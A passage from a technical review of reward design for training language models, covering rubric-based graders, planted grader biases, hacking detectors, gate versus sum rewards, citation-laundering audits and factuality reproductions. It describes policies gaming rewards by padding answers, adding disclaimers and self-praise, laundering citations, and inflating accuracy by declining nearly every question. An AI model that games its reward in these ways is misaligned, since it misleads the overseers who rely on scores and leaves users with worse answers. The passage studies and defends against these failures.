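To test the criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the final model from the medical run that used the strong grader. The same three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

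Without the rubric, the judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The training grader is unlikely to explain these results, since the panel itself favoured the trained model when it used the rubric. Still, the overall rating fell less with a stronger grader, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even the best of the four trained models, from the science run with the strong grader, won only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

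### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues' proposed explanation is that rubrics mostly reward including things. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize a fault carried 8.6%. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but an answer can be wrong, vague or long-winded in far too many ways to list.

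| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or layout | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoidance of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
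| Correct statements throughout | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to an answer, improved most. The largest category is specific statements, the kind of assertive criterion that Shao and colleagues recommend for research agents. These criteria reward the right fact but don't penalize false statements elsewhere in the answer.

Suppose another sentence has a one in five chance of matching a criterion worth 2% of the marks. Adding it raises the expected score by 0.4% of the marks, and a false sentence loses marks only if it matches one of the few criteria that penalize faults. Chen and colleagues' claim-checking reward, by contrast, penalizes every unsupported claim. Over the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

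The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to give longer answers, while meeting more of the fault criteria was not linked to longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. They also ran each configuration only once and relied on language models to judge quality throughout.

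The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline. Judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The accuracy rating was also based on the number of errors, with answers containing five or more receiving the lowest rating. The number of false claims tended to rise as an answer met more inclusion criteria, but the share of claims that were false did not. The fall in the accuracy rating may therefore partly reflect length. A patient with a medical question would probably still prefer the shorter answer, but someone who commissioned a long report might value the added completeness more.

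On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This smaller decline must come from the different questions. Fault criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, but that can't explain the difference, because the model had trained on the original rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings never saw HealthBench's.

### Planting a flaw in the grader

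A real grader has many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a bad habit in the policy to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they add one known bias to an ordinary grader. The reward is

rubric score + 0.5 × [1 if the text has the favoured feature, otherwise 0]

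The favoured feature was particular words, a fixed layout, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained on the total reward, while the researchers tracked its two parts separately. They tested each bias on an instruction-following task and a medical task, and hacking appeared in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover.

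The medical results show how much a single bias can cost.

| Training on medical prompts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Ordinary grader | 47.4 |
| Bias toward certain words | 44.4 |
| Bias toward blessings | 43.2 |
| Bias toward self-praise | 36.1 |

The grader's bias toward self-praise left the model worse than it was before training. Because the rubric and the rest of the grader stayed the same, this is more direct evidence that a grader's flaws cause harm than a comparison of two commercial models would be. However, the 0.5 bonus for self-praise is probably larger than most accidental preferences in a strong grader.

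The damage could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare answers, the instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained with the ordinary grader. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shared some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

The policy began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On the medical task, this happened around step 68 for blessings, step 91 for favoured words and step 460 for self-praise. To explain the difference, Wang, Hao and colleagues divided the odds of each feature appearing in good answers by its odds in poor ones over the first 60 steps. The ratios were 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 respectively, and the instruction-following runs followed the same order. When good answers often contain the favoured feature,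 training on quality also makes the feature more common, so the policy soon receives the bonus. If this holds more widely, the first biases a policy exploits will often be preferences for features that good answers also have, which are hard for a developer to recognise as biases.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and then searches for the step at which the shortcut spread. Its best version found a starting point in all six runs, on average 20 steps from the reference starting point. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent only detects hacking,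 so the developer still has to repair the grader or the rubric.

### Making each criterion less reliable

Rubric Dropout ignores a random selection of criteria at each step, leaving the grader and the rubric's wording unchanged. Yang and colleagues offer a statistical argument for why this might help, which they present as an intuition, not an established explanation. Suppose two drafts each lead their group's average by 4 points. The first owes its lead to a single criterion worth 4 points, and the second leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of only 1. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the draft that is better in several ways.

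Duplicate criteria weaken ordinary dropout. One of the researchers' medical rubrics has several slightly different criteria about the same age range. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped similarly worded criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which they call block dropout. In six comparisons, block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points on the stronger grader's score.

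Those gains are less certain than they look because Yang and colleagues trained most configurations only once. They did run both kinds of dropout twice on the medical prompts with a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 23.2 (single run) | – |
| Ordinary dropout | 26.2 | 23.1 |
| Block dropout | 25.1 | 25.9 |

Ordinary dropout's reported 3.0-point gain over no dropout appears in the earlier run but not in the later one. Block dropout's 2.8-point advantage comes from the later runs, and in the earlier runs it does worse. The largest model's improvement of up to 7 points on science questions is much larger than this variation between runs, but most of the medical gains are not.

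The opposite approach, which gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary most between drafts, scored 27.0 on the medical prompts with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric. Such a small difference in one run is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about DR Tulu's practice of keeping the added criteria whose scores vary most.

Dropout addresses only part of the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found. The training grader was GPT-4o mini throughout, so the experiments don't show whether dropout adds anything when the grader is strong. The independent grader also applied rubrics, so it could detect undeserved credit but not faults those rubrics didn't cover.

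### Sharper criteria for the best drafts

The other two remedies change the criteria before training begins. *Chasing the Tail* (presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026) starts from a calculation about where errors in a reward matter most. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained policy gives each text a probability proportional to

probability under the reference model × exp(reward ÷ β)

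If rewards for the reference model's texts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the trained policy draws about 63% of its texts from the highest-scoring tenth and less than 1% from the lower half. Mistakes in ranking the best drafts therefore affect much more of what the policy writes than mistakes in ranking poor ones. A grader's accuracy on an untrained model's answers, such as the 92% in Mahmoud and colleagues' test, may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the texts that training favours.

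To score the best answers more accurately, GPT-4.1 compares two strong answers to a prompt, identifies how they differ, and rewrites the rubric to reflect the difference. In the full version, the program scores a pool of answers from several leading models with the current rubric, takes the best two, and repeats the process. In one case, two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one did.

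The table shows how often each kind of rubric identified the better of two strong drafts, according to GPT-4.1, and how well a model trained on health prompts then performed.

| Rubric | Better draft identified | HealthBench | Wins against a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 30.0% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 29.1% | 22.4% |
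| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 45.8% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 49.2% | 33.5% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 47.9% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Ties count as failures in the first column, so scores below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the HealthBench gain is more convincing. Over-optimisation still set in eventually.

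This method may also worsen the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. The most common change to the health rubrics, at 16.7% of changes, was to require an explicit statement or justification. New penalties and prohibitions made up only 6.6%, and they came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing excellent ones. Two excellent answers tend to differ in what they include, so comparing them reveals few of the faults that a policy might learn.

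### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for those faults on purpose in *Rubric Armor*. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model writes a bad answer intended to earn full marks. If the grader gives it full marks, a separate judge checks that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the rubric's other valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

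In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer earned full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write the rubrics and GPT-4.1 mini to apply them.

| Method | Average accuracy |
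|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Model describes possible faults but writes no bad answer | 71.7% |
| Model writes an answer without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The second and third rows suggest that the benefit comes from testing the rubric against actual bad answers. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little. Repair barely lengthened the rubrics (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average in one test), so the method seems to improve existing criteria more than it adds new ones.

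Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, *Chasing the Tail* had a slightly higher ordinary win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor had a higher length-adjusted rate (33.6% against 31.9%), which suggests that its rubrics encouraged less padding. With the newer Qwen3-4B, most of RubricArmor's leads over the next-best method were below one point.

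The researchers call this indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces hacking, which seems fair. They report final benchmark scores, which don't show whether an independent score fell while the reward kept rising. A policy may also discover shortcuts that the attacking model never tried. The Paris example shows how hard such shortcuts are to prevent, since a check on the city's location won't catch a false statement about its population. A claim checker could catch more of these errors than another rubric item would.

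### An experiment that could settle it

No published experiment described here varies the strength of the grader and the balance of the rubric separately. A useful one would train the same policy in four ways, pairing a weak or strong grader with either the original rubrics or rubrics that give much more weight to faults. Each combination would need several runs, because Yang and colleagues' repeated runs differed so much. Experts who can't see the rubrics would compare the trained models' answers with the untrained model's, and a claim checker would measure both the number and the share of false claims. Comparing answers of similar length would also show how much of the experts' preference came from a dislike of padding.

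If experts preferred answers from a model trained with a strong grader and the original rubrics to the untrained model's, little of the case against those rubrics would remain, and the earlier result would seem to come from the judges' instructions. If experts preferred the trained model only when the rubrics also penalized faults, the main remaining problem would be incomplete criteria. If experts still preferred the untrained model when training used a strong grader and balanced rubrics, improving the grader and the rubrics would not be enough, and developers would have more reason to rely on early stopping and other safeguards outside the reward.

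## Should the parts of a reward add up, or should one failure void the rest?

A developer who marks a report on several qualities, such as accuracy, sourcing and readability, has to combine the marks into a single reward. If the developer adds them, a high mark on one quality can make up for a low mark on another. The alternative is a gate, a condition that a draft must meet before its other marks count.

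Of two hypothetical drafts about the blood pressure drug, Draft A reads well but cites a trial that does not exist, while Draft B is clumsy but cites only real sources.

| | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Style | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Genuine sources | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward as a sum | | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Reward with a gate on sources | | 0 | 0.72 |

When the scores are summed, A gains 0.18 for better style and 0.05 for better coverage, which together outweigh the 0.2 it loses for the false source. Under the gate, no gains elsewhere can offset the false source.

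The developer could also keep the sum and give sources more weight. With the other weights unchanged, B wins once sources are worth more than 0.23. If they are worth more than 0.8, the most that coverage and style can add up to, every draft with genuine sources outranks every draft with a false one, as it would under a gate. Unlike a gate, the sum still ranks the failing drafts against each other.

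### Easy marks crowd out hard ones

Training makes the weakness of sums worse, because some parts of the reward are much easier to earn than others. Suppose a solution earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for being brief. A policy that reasons at length and is right 40% of the time averages 0.4, while one that answers immediately and is right 10% of the time averages 1.1.

Li, Woo and colleagues prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) that a simplified form of GRPO ends up favouring the side reward in such cases, wherever training starts. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts. Their method, which does not treat the two rewards as equals, reached 58.1%, with answers 44% shorter than those from training on correctness alone. In a report, marks for headings and disclaimers are easier to earn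 than marks for reconciling two conflicting studies.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding two rewards with multiplying them. One reward came from a program that checks solutions, and the other from a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the policy's solutions from human ones. On a coding task where cheating was easy to learn and easy for the discriminator to detect, adding the rewards still gave cheating solutions a positive total because they passed the program's check, while multiplying them gave zero. On bug fixing, the choice made little difference. Multiplying seems to help most when the policy can easily learn a shortcut that another part of the reward can detect.

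*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes a similar case in which an agent received extra reward for good working habits. The agent learned to raise its reward while its answers got worse. This stopped when the agent could earn the extra reward only with a correct answer, so the paper recommends adding a gate of this kind instead of adjusting the reward weights. C-GRPO applies the same principle by giving no credit for evidence when the answer is wrong.

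### A gate on contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a single pass-or-fail check as the whole reward. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward gives a draft 1 if a grader finds no contradiction between the draft and the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise.

Before training, a program searches Google for each prompt, using a reference answer as the query, and saves up to ten web pages. During training, it picks the eight saved passages that best match the draft. The grader, Qwen3-32B, then compares the whole draft with those passages in one pass. This made the process two to four times faster than extracting and checking every claim.

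This rule is looser than the paper's summary, which describes it as rewarding only text that is entirely correct. The grader is instructed to pass claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and not to count omissions as errors. Song and colleagues found that search results rarely contradict unsupported claims, so an invented detail too obscure to appear in the evidence would usually pass. But the rule also avoids penalizing true statements about causes and comparisons that search results cannot confirm.

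The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of answers.

| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Overall mark from a judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded, from VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
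| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the binary reward reduced errors only slightly more than the graded one, although the gap was larger for the 4-billion-parameter model (37.7% against 46.9%). The clearest difference was on AlpacaEval. The graded reward led the model to write true but general or irrelevant statements, and its score fell by 12.5 points. The binary reward did not have this effect. In biographies, it cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but barely changed the number of correct ones (8.8 to 8.6).

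This doesn't show that a gate beats a well-designed sum. The graded reward, as described, has no term for relevance like the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to stop their model from drifting into irrelevant facts. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped the graded runs after 1,000 steps to limit the damage, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000.

They also tried three intermediate designs. One gave 1 to any draft with a VeriScore result above 0.5, another rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and the last asked the grader for a rating from 0 to 10. All three reduced the quality of the answers. The version that worked used a two-valued reward, looked only for contradictions, and judged the draft as a whole; neither of the first two features was enough on its own.

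### Why the model still answers questions

Under the binary reward, "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a right answer. A model with a chance p of being right earns p on average by answering and 1 by declining, so the reward alone never favors answering, and the incentive to answer comes from the KL penalty.

Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 for this model. At that setting, the policy that best balances the reward and the penalty would almost never give a failing answer, and its passing answers would keep their original proportions relative to each other. Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 90% of the time, declines 1% of the time and is otherwise wrong. With the wrong answers gone, the new policy would be right about 99% of the time. On another question, if the original model is right 1% of the time and declines 4% of the time, the new policy would decline 80%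 of the time.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but the results follow the same pattern. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

### A later comparison

Luo and colleagues trained five models with both kinds of reward. Their graded reward included terms for detail and relevance. The table shows the combined VeriScore result for precision and recall, averaged over five benchmarks.

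| Model | Original | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, which suggests that much of the gate's earlier advantage came from comparing it with a weak graded reward. Neither reward improved the two smaller Qwen models much. The Llama models gained because they made more supported claims, while their precision rose only slightly or fell.

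The results for biographies are harder to reconcile. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the binary reward cut the share of incorrect claims written by Qwen3-8B from 76.2% to 45.8%. In the later experiment, the same model's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The training questions differed, and Luo and colleagues were comparing both rewards with their own method, so they had less reason to tune either.

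### When nearly every draft fails

If one detected error voids the whole reward, a longer text is less likely to earn it. Suppose each claim independently has a 10% chance of containing an error that the grader detects. Each added claim then multiplies the text's chance of passing by 0.9.

| Claims in the draft | Chance that the draft passes | Chance that all eight drafts in a group fail |
|---|---|---|
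| 5 | 59% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 30 | 4% | 71% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% |

When all eight drafts fail, they get the same score, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO, even if one draft has a single error and another has twenty.

The groups that do produce an update favour short drafts. If one draft in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. In a group with seven drafts of 30 claims and one of 5 claims, the short draft is 14 times as likely to pass as any particular long one. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied the KL penalty, they found that a model trained with β at 0.001 learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and that tripling β prevented this. Their main 8-billion-parameter model used the lower setting, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

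*What Broke &amp; Why* gives a similar warning. Its gate worked because its correctness measure gave partial credit, so a fair share of attempts scored above 0. For tasks where almost every attempt scores 0, it recommends first training the model to imitate good examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

Gates have two other weaknesses for reports. Once a draft contains one false source, adding ten more doesn't lower the reward further. A gate also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of true claims as false, a flawless report with 50 claims fails 64% of the time. If the scores were added instead, the same mistakes would remove about 2% of the marks for accuracy. Gates are therefore safest for conditions that a program can check exactly, such as whether the agent retrieved the page it cites.

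### Partial gates

Some designs apply the all-or-nothing rule to part of the reward. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent trained on rubric scores to write reports. The grader marks each criterion as fully, partly or not satisfied. At first, these marks were worth 1, 0.5 and 0. But strong models disagreed with one another and with human experts most often about "partly satisfied", so StepFun removed the 0.5 value.

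| Grader's mark | First version | Criterion for a desired quality | Criterion for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly satisfied | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Not satisfied | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each criterion is all-or-nothing, and faults have negative weights, so a partial fault lowers the total as much as a complete one. The program adds the weighted marks, so a report that fails one criterion can still earn the marks for the others.

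The mapping removes the reward for half-meeting a requirement. Giving that reward was a common grader error in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The mapping helps only if the grader recognises that the requirement is half met. It also discards information, because four drafts with marks of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 on a desired quality all get 0. StepFun says the mapping speeds up learning. The agent's reward rose steadily during training, but that alone doesn't show whether it learned faster than it would have with the original marks.

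Multiplying rewards gives a softer gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that when the main reward is either 0 or 1, multiplying it by a score for brevity has the same effect as a gate. When the main reward is graded, the benefit of brevity grows with quality. If brevity can raise the main reward by up to 20%, it adds at most 0.18 for an answer of quality 0.9 and 0.02 for one of quality 0.1. In the experiments, adding the rewards with a fixed quality threshold did worse than multiplying them and led to overly short answers.

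Another option is a one-way veto, which *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses for image generation. If a checker detects a known trick, the program cancels any positive reward and leaves a negative one unchanged, but avoiding the trick earns no extra reward. In writing, the same veto would deny a blank page the marks that some rubrics give it for containing no faults.

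A developer can also keep the sum but change its weights during training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes giving more weight to qualities that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving, and less to those the policy has mastered. This did better than fixed weights in several settings, including writing with citations. Changing the weights makes neglect of one quality less likely over a whole run, but at any step a high score on another quality can still offset a false source.

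### Checking a sum before training

A developer who adds up the parts of a reward needs to know whether a serious fault can still be rewarded. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) test this without training anything. They corrupt one part of the saved record of a search agent's run and recalculate the reward. The corruption succeeds if the new reward is at least as high as the old one.

The main test used runs by Qwen3-8B on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. It left 593 questions on which all three of these edits were possible:

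- Delete every search, but keep the answer and its citations.
- Replace a citation with an identifier that doesn't exist.
- Replace a citation with a real passage from the document collection that the agent never retrieved.

Liu and colleagues call the last of these "citation laundering". For each run, a program finds up to eight substitute passages that share words with the question and the answer. The program has no access to the correct answer or the benchmark's list of supporting passages.

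A reward based only on the final answer penalized none of these edits, because the answer stayed the same. Subtracting a penalty for each tool call was worse, because deleting the searches then raised the reward.

The combined reward adds points for the quality of the answer (weighted 1.15), the evidence (1.05) and the output's form (0.30). It subtracts points for tool calls, invalid actions and length, and up to another 0.55 in proportion to how many of seven warning flags a run triggers. One flag detects citations to passages the agent never retrieved, but triggering it subtracts only 0.55 ÷ 7, or about 0.08.

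The table shows how often each edit succeeded.

| Reward | Searches deleted | Nonexistent citation | Unretrieved passage, first substitute | Unretrieved passage, highest-scoring substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined reward | 0 | 0 | 4.30% | 6.66% |
| Combined reward with a stronger retrieval check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined reward with a larger set of penalties | 0 | 0 | 1.69% | 3.37% |

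The stronger check subtracts another 1.2 if any citation points to a real passage that the agent did not retrieve. Liu and colleagues tried every combination of three such checks, one for each edit, and found this one was enough by itself. Even with no successes in 593 questions, the true success rate could be as high as 0.5%.

Laundering succeeded less often as the penalty grew, falling from 4.0% of the time with a penalty of 0.3 to 3.2% with 0.6 and 0% with 1.2. The largest gain from laundering under the combined reward was 0.81375, so any penalty above that would have blocked every edit in the test. As in the example of the two drafts, a sum behaves like a gate once the penalty exceeds the most that the rest of the reward can add.

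The weakness appeared with more than one model and more than one way of finding passages. On saved runs from four models, the highest-scoring substitute succeeded between 10.6% and 19.6% of the time under the combined reward. The stronger check again reduced this to zero.

### How extra penalties let the fault back in

The larger set of penalties included the same stronger check, yet some laundered citations succeeded again. It also penalized runs that cited a passage missing from the benchmark's list of supporting passages. In one saved run, replacing a genuine citation removed a 0.8 penalty because the original passage wasn't on the list.

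| Effect of replacing the citation | Change in reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Gain under the combined reward | +0.81375 | +0.81375 |
| New penalty for an unretrieved passage | −1.2 | −0.38625 |
| Old penalty for an unlisted passage disappears | +0.8 | +0.41375 |

The corrupted run scores higher than the honest one. The penalty for unretrieved passages would have had to exceed 1.61 to prevent this. Among runs that started with the 0.8 penalty, every successful case lost it. When the original run did not have that penalty, even the highest-scoring substitute succeeded only 0.22% of the time.

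An average would have hidden the problem, because replacing a citation with the highest-scoring substitute lowered the mean reward by 2.132 under the larger set and by 1.689 under the single stronger check, so the larger set looked safer. It also penalized about a quarter of the runs that had followed all the basic rules, mostly because the benchmark's list omits some reasonable sources.

An extra penalty is safe if the corruption can never remove it. Otherwise, the developer can compare runs by the retrieval check first and use the rest of the reward only to break ties, so that no other term can cancel a failed check.

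### Few violations to learn from

Liu and colleagues then trained one agent with the combined reward and another with the stronger check added. Everything else was the same, including the starting model and the order of questions. They tested both on 256 new questions from each of the three benchmarks.

With the stronger check, citation precision was 2.02 percentage points higher and the rate of unsupported citations was 1.69 points lower. As a safeguard, the researchers required that the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy rule out a loss of 2 points or more. Two of the three benchmarks met this condition. On the third, MuSiQue, accuracy fell by 0.78 points, and the interval extended to a loss of 3.52 points.

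The new penalty is unlikely to have caused the better citations. Only 18 of the 58,368 trajectories from training with the stronger check contained the violation. They fell into seven groups of eight, and the penalty did not change the advantages in two of those groups, so it directly affected learning in only five of about 7,300 groups. Small early differences can make two training runs diverge, and there was only one run of each kind. The confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for this variation between runs.

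GRPO cancels a correct penalty if every draft in the group incurs it. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for the two groups, but two full groups of eight would account for 16 of the 18 violations and leave only two for the other five groups. Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase a penalty. If seven drafts tie and the eighth is already behind, the eighth's advantage is −2.65 whether it trails by 0.1 or by 1.3.

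The agent trained with the stronger check did not commit fewer violations either. The agent trained without it committed none in 3,840 test runs, and the agent trained with it committed seven. The difference is too small to show that the check did harm, but there is no sign that it taught the agent to avoid violations.

### What to test before using a reward

Testing a reward on edited drafts takes far fewer resources than training, so it makes sense to do it first. To test a reward for report writing, a developer could take good drafts and replace a citation, change a figure, remove an important limitation or add a page of true but irrelevant facts. Each change should lower the reward, and a tie should count as a failure. The developer should repeat the test whenever the reward gains a new term, and examine individual cases as well as the average. If the reward has a gate, the original drafts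 should pass it, because a draft that fails already scores 0 and adding faults can't lower its score.

The developer should also count how often the current policy commits each fault, and how often a group includes both drafts with the fault and drafts without it. A penalty for a fault that almost never occurs can still protect against a shortcut the policy finds later, but it will have little effect on training at first. If almost no draft passes a gate, the developer needs to add easier tasks or partial credit before training can begin.

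This kind of audit covers only the edits somebody thought to try. Liu and colleagues used citations with fixed identifiers and a closed collection of documents, and their retrieval check still needs to be paired with a separate test of whether each passage supports its claim.

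## Do the reported gains hold up, and what does the checking cost?

Most of the gains in the earlier sections were measured by the people who designed the reward. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more accurate. They followed each method's paper as closely as they could, then used each method to train the same model and scored the results in the same way.

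The five methods reward a model as follows:

- Lin, in *FLAME*, ranks answers to factual questions by factual precision and trains the model to prefer the more precise ones.
- *FactAlign* (2024) labels whole answers, and single sentences within them, as desirable or undesirable according to how well the evidence supports them.
- KnowRL uses the +2/−1/+1 scoring that gives credit for declining, with further marks for format and for facts in the reasoning.
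- FactGRPO, Amatya and colleagues' name for the method of Chen and colleagues, rewards the share of supported claims and adds a bonus for relevance.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds this estimate to the prompt, and gives a reward that depends on both the estimate and the answer.

### Rebuilding each method

None of the five reproduced in full.

| Method | Published result | Reproduction |
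|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biographies | 5.6 points better than standard training | 2.6 points better |
| FLAME, helpfulness | Wins 51.2% of comparisons with standard training | Wins 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Combined precision and recall up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on short questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biographies | Precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
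| FAITH, without its final retrieval stage | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

Some of these failures are less damaging than they look. Lin claimed that FLAME makes answers more factual without weakening the model's ability to follow instructions. The claim about instructions failed when Amatya and colleagues tested it, but they had to substitute their own reward models because the originals were never released. Their FactAlign run left out a set of general training data, and the original paper also found no improvement without that data. The released FactAlign model did score 2.7 points higher than the model it was trained from.

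The FactGRPO run covered 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so training had barely begun to increase it. Amatya and colleagues therefore expected a small gain, and they say the run is not a test of the method because it used only a tenth of the training budget.

KnowRL's numbers were reproduced, but they mean little because its accuracy figure leaves out the questions that the model declined. The original model attempted 449 of 500 questions and got nine right, which is 2.0%. The released KnowRL model raised its score to 5.7% by declining 93% of the questions. It attempted 35 and got two right.

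In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs with the KnowRL reward, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of questions. These runs either used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, or skipped the stage in which the model first imitates good examples. The fifth run followed the paper, and the model declined only 0.2% of questions. But its average reward was about −0.64, while declining every question would have earned at least 0 even with faulty formatting. The model kept answering because training had not led it to this higher-reward behavior, so the success is fragile.

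Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about the differences between their papers and their released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied. They supplied missing data and confirmed that they had lost a configuration file. None of the other groups appears to have published a response. At least one listed discrepancy is easy to explain. The released FactGRPO code gives no weight to the number of supported claims, which is the setting Chen and colleagues used for their main model.

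### Five methods on one model

For the direct comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained every method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained only adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. The tests included 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 817 questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, 495 requests for biographies, and 253 general requests for information from Alpaca-Fact. The last two columns of the table combine precision and recall after a language model has removed claims that don't address the request. All figures are percentages.

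| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biography precision | Biographies, relevant claims only | Alpaca-Fact, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
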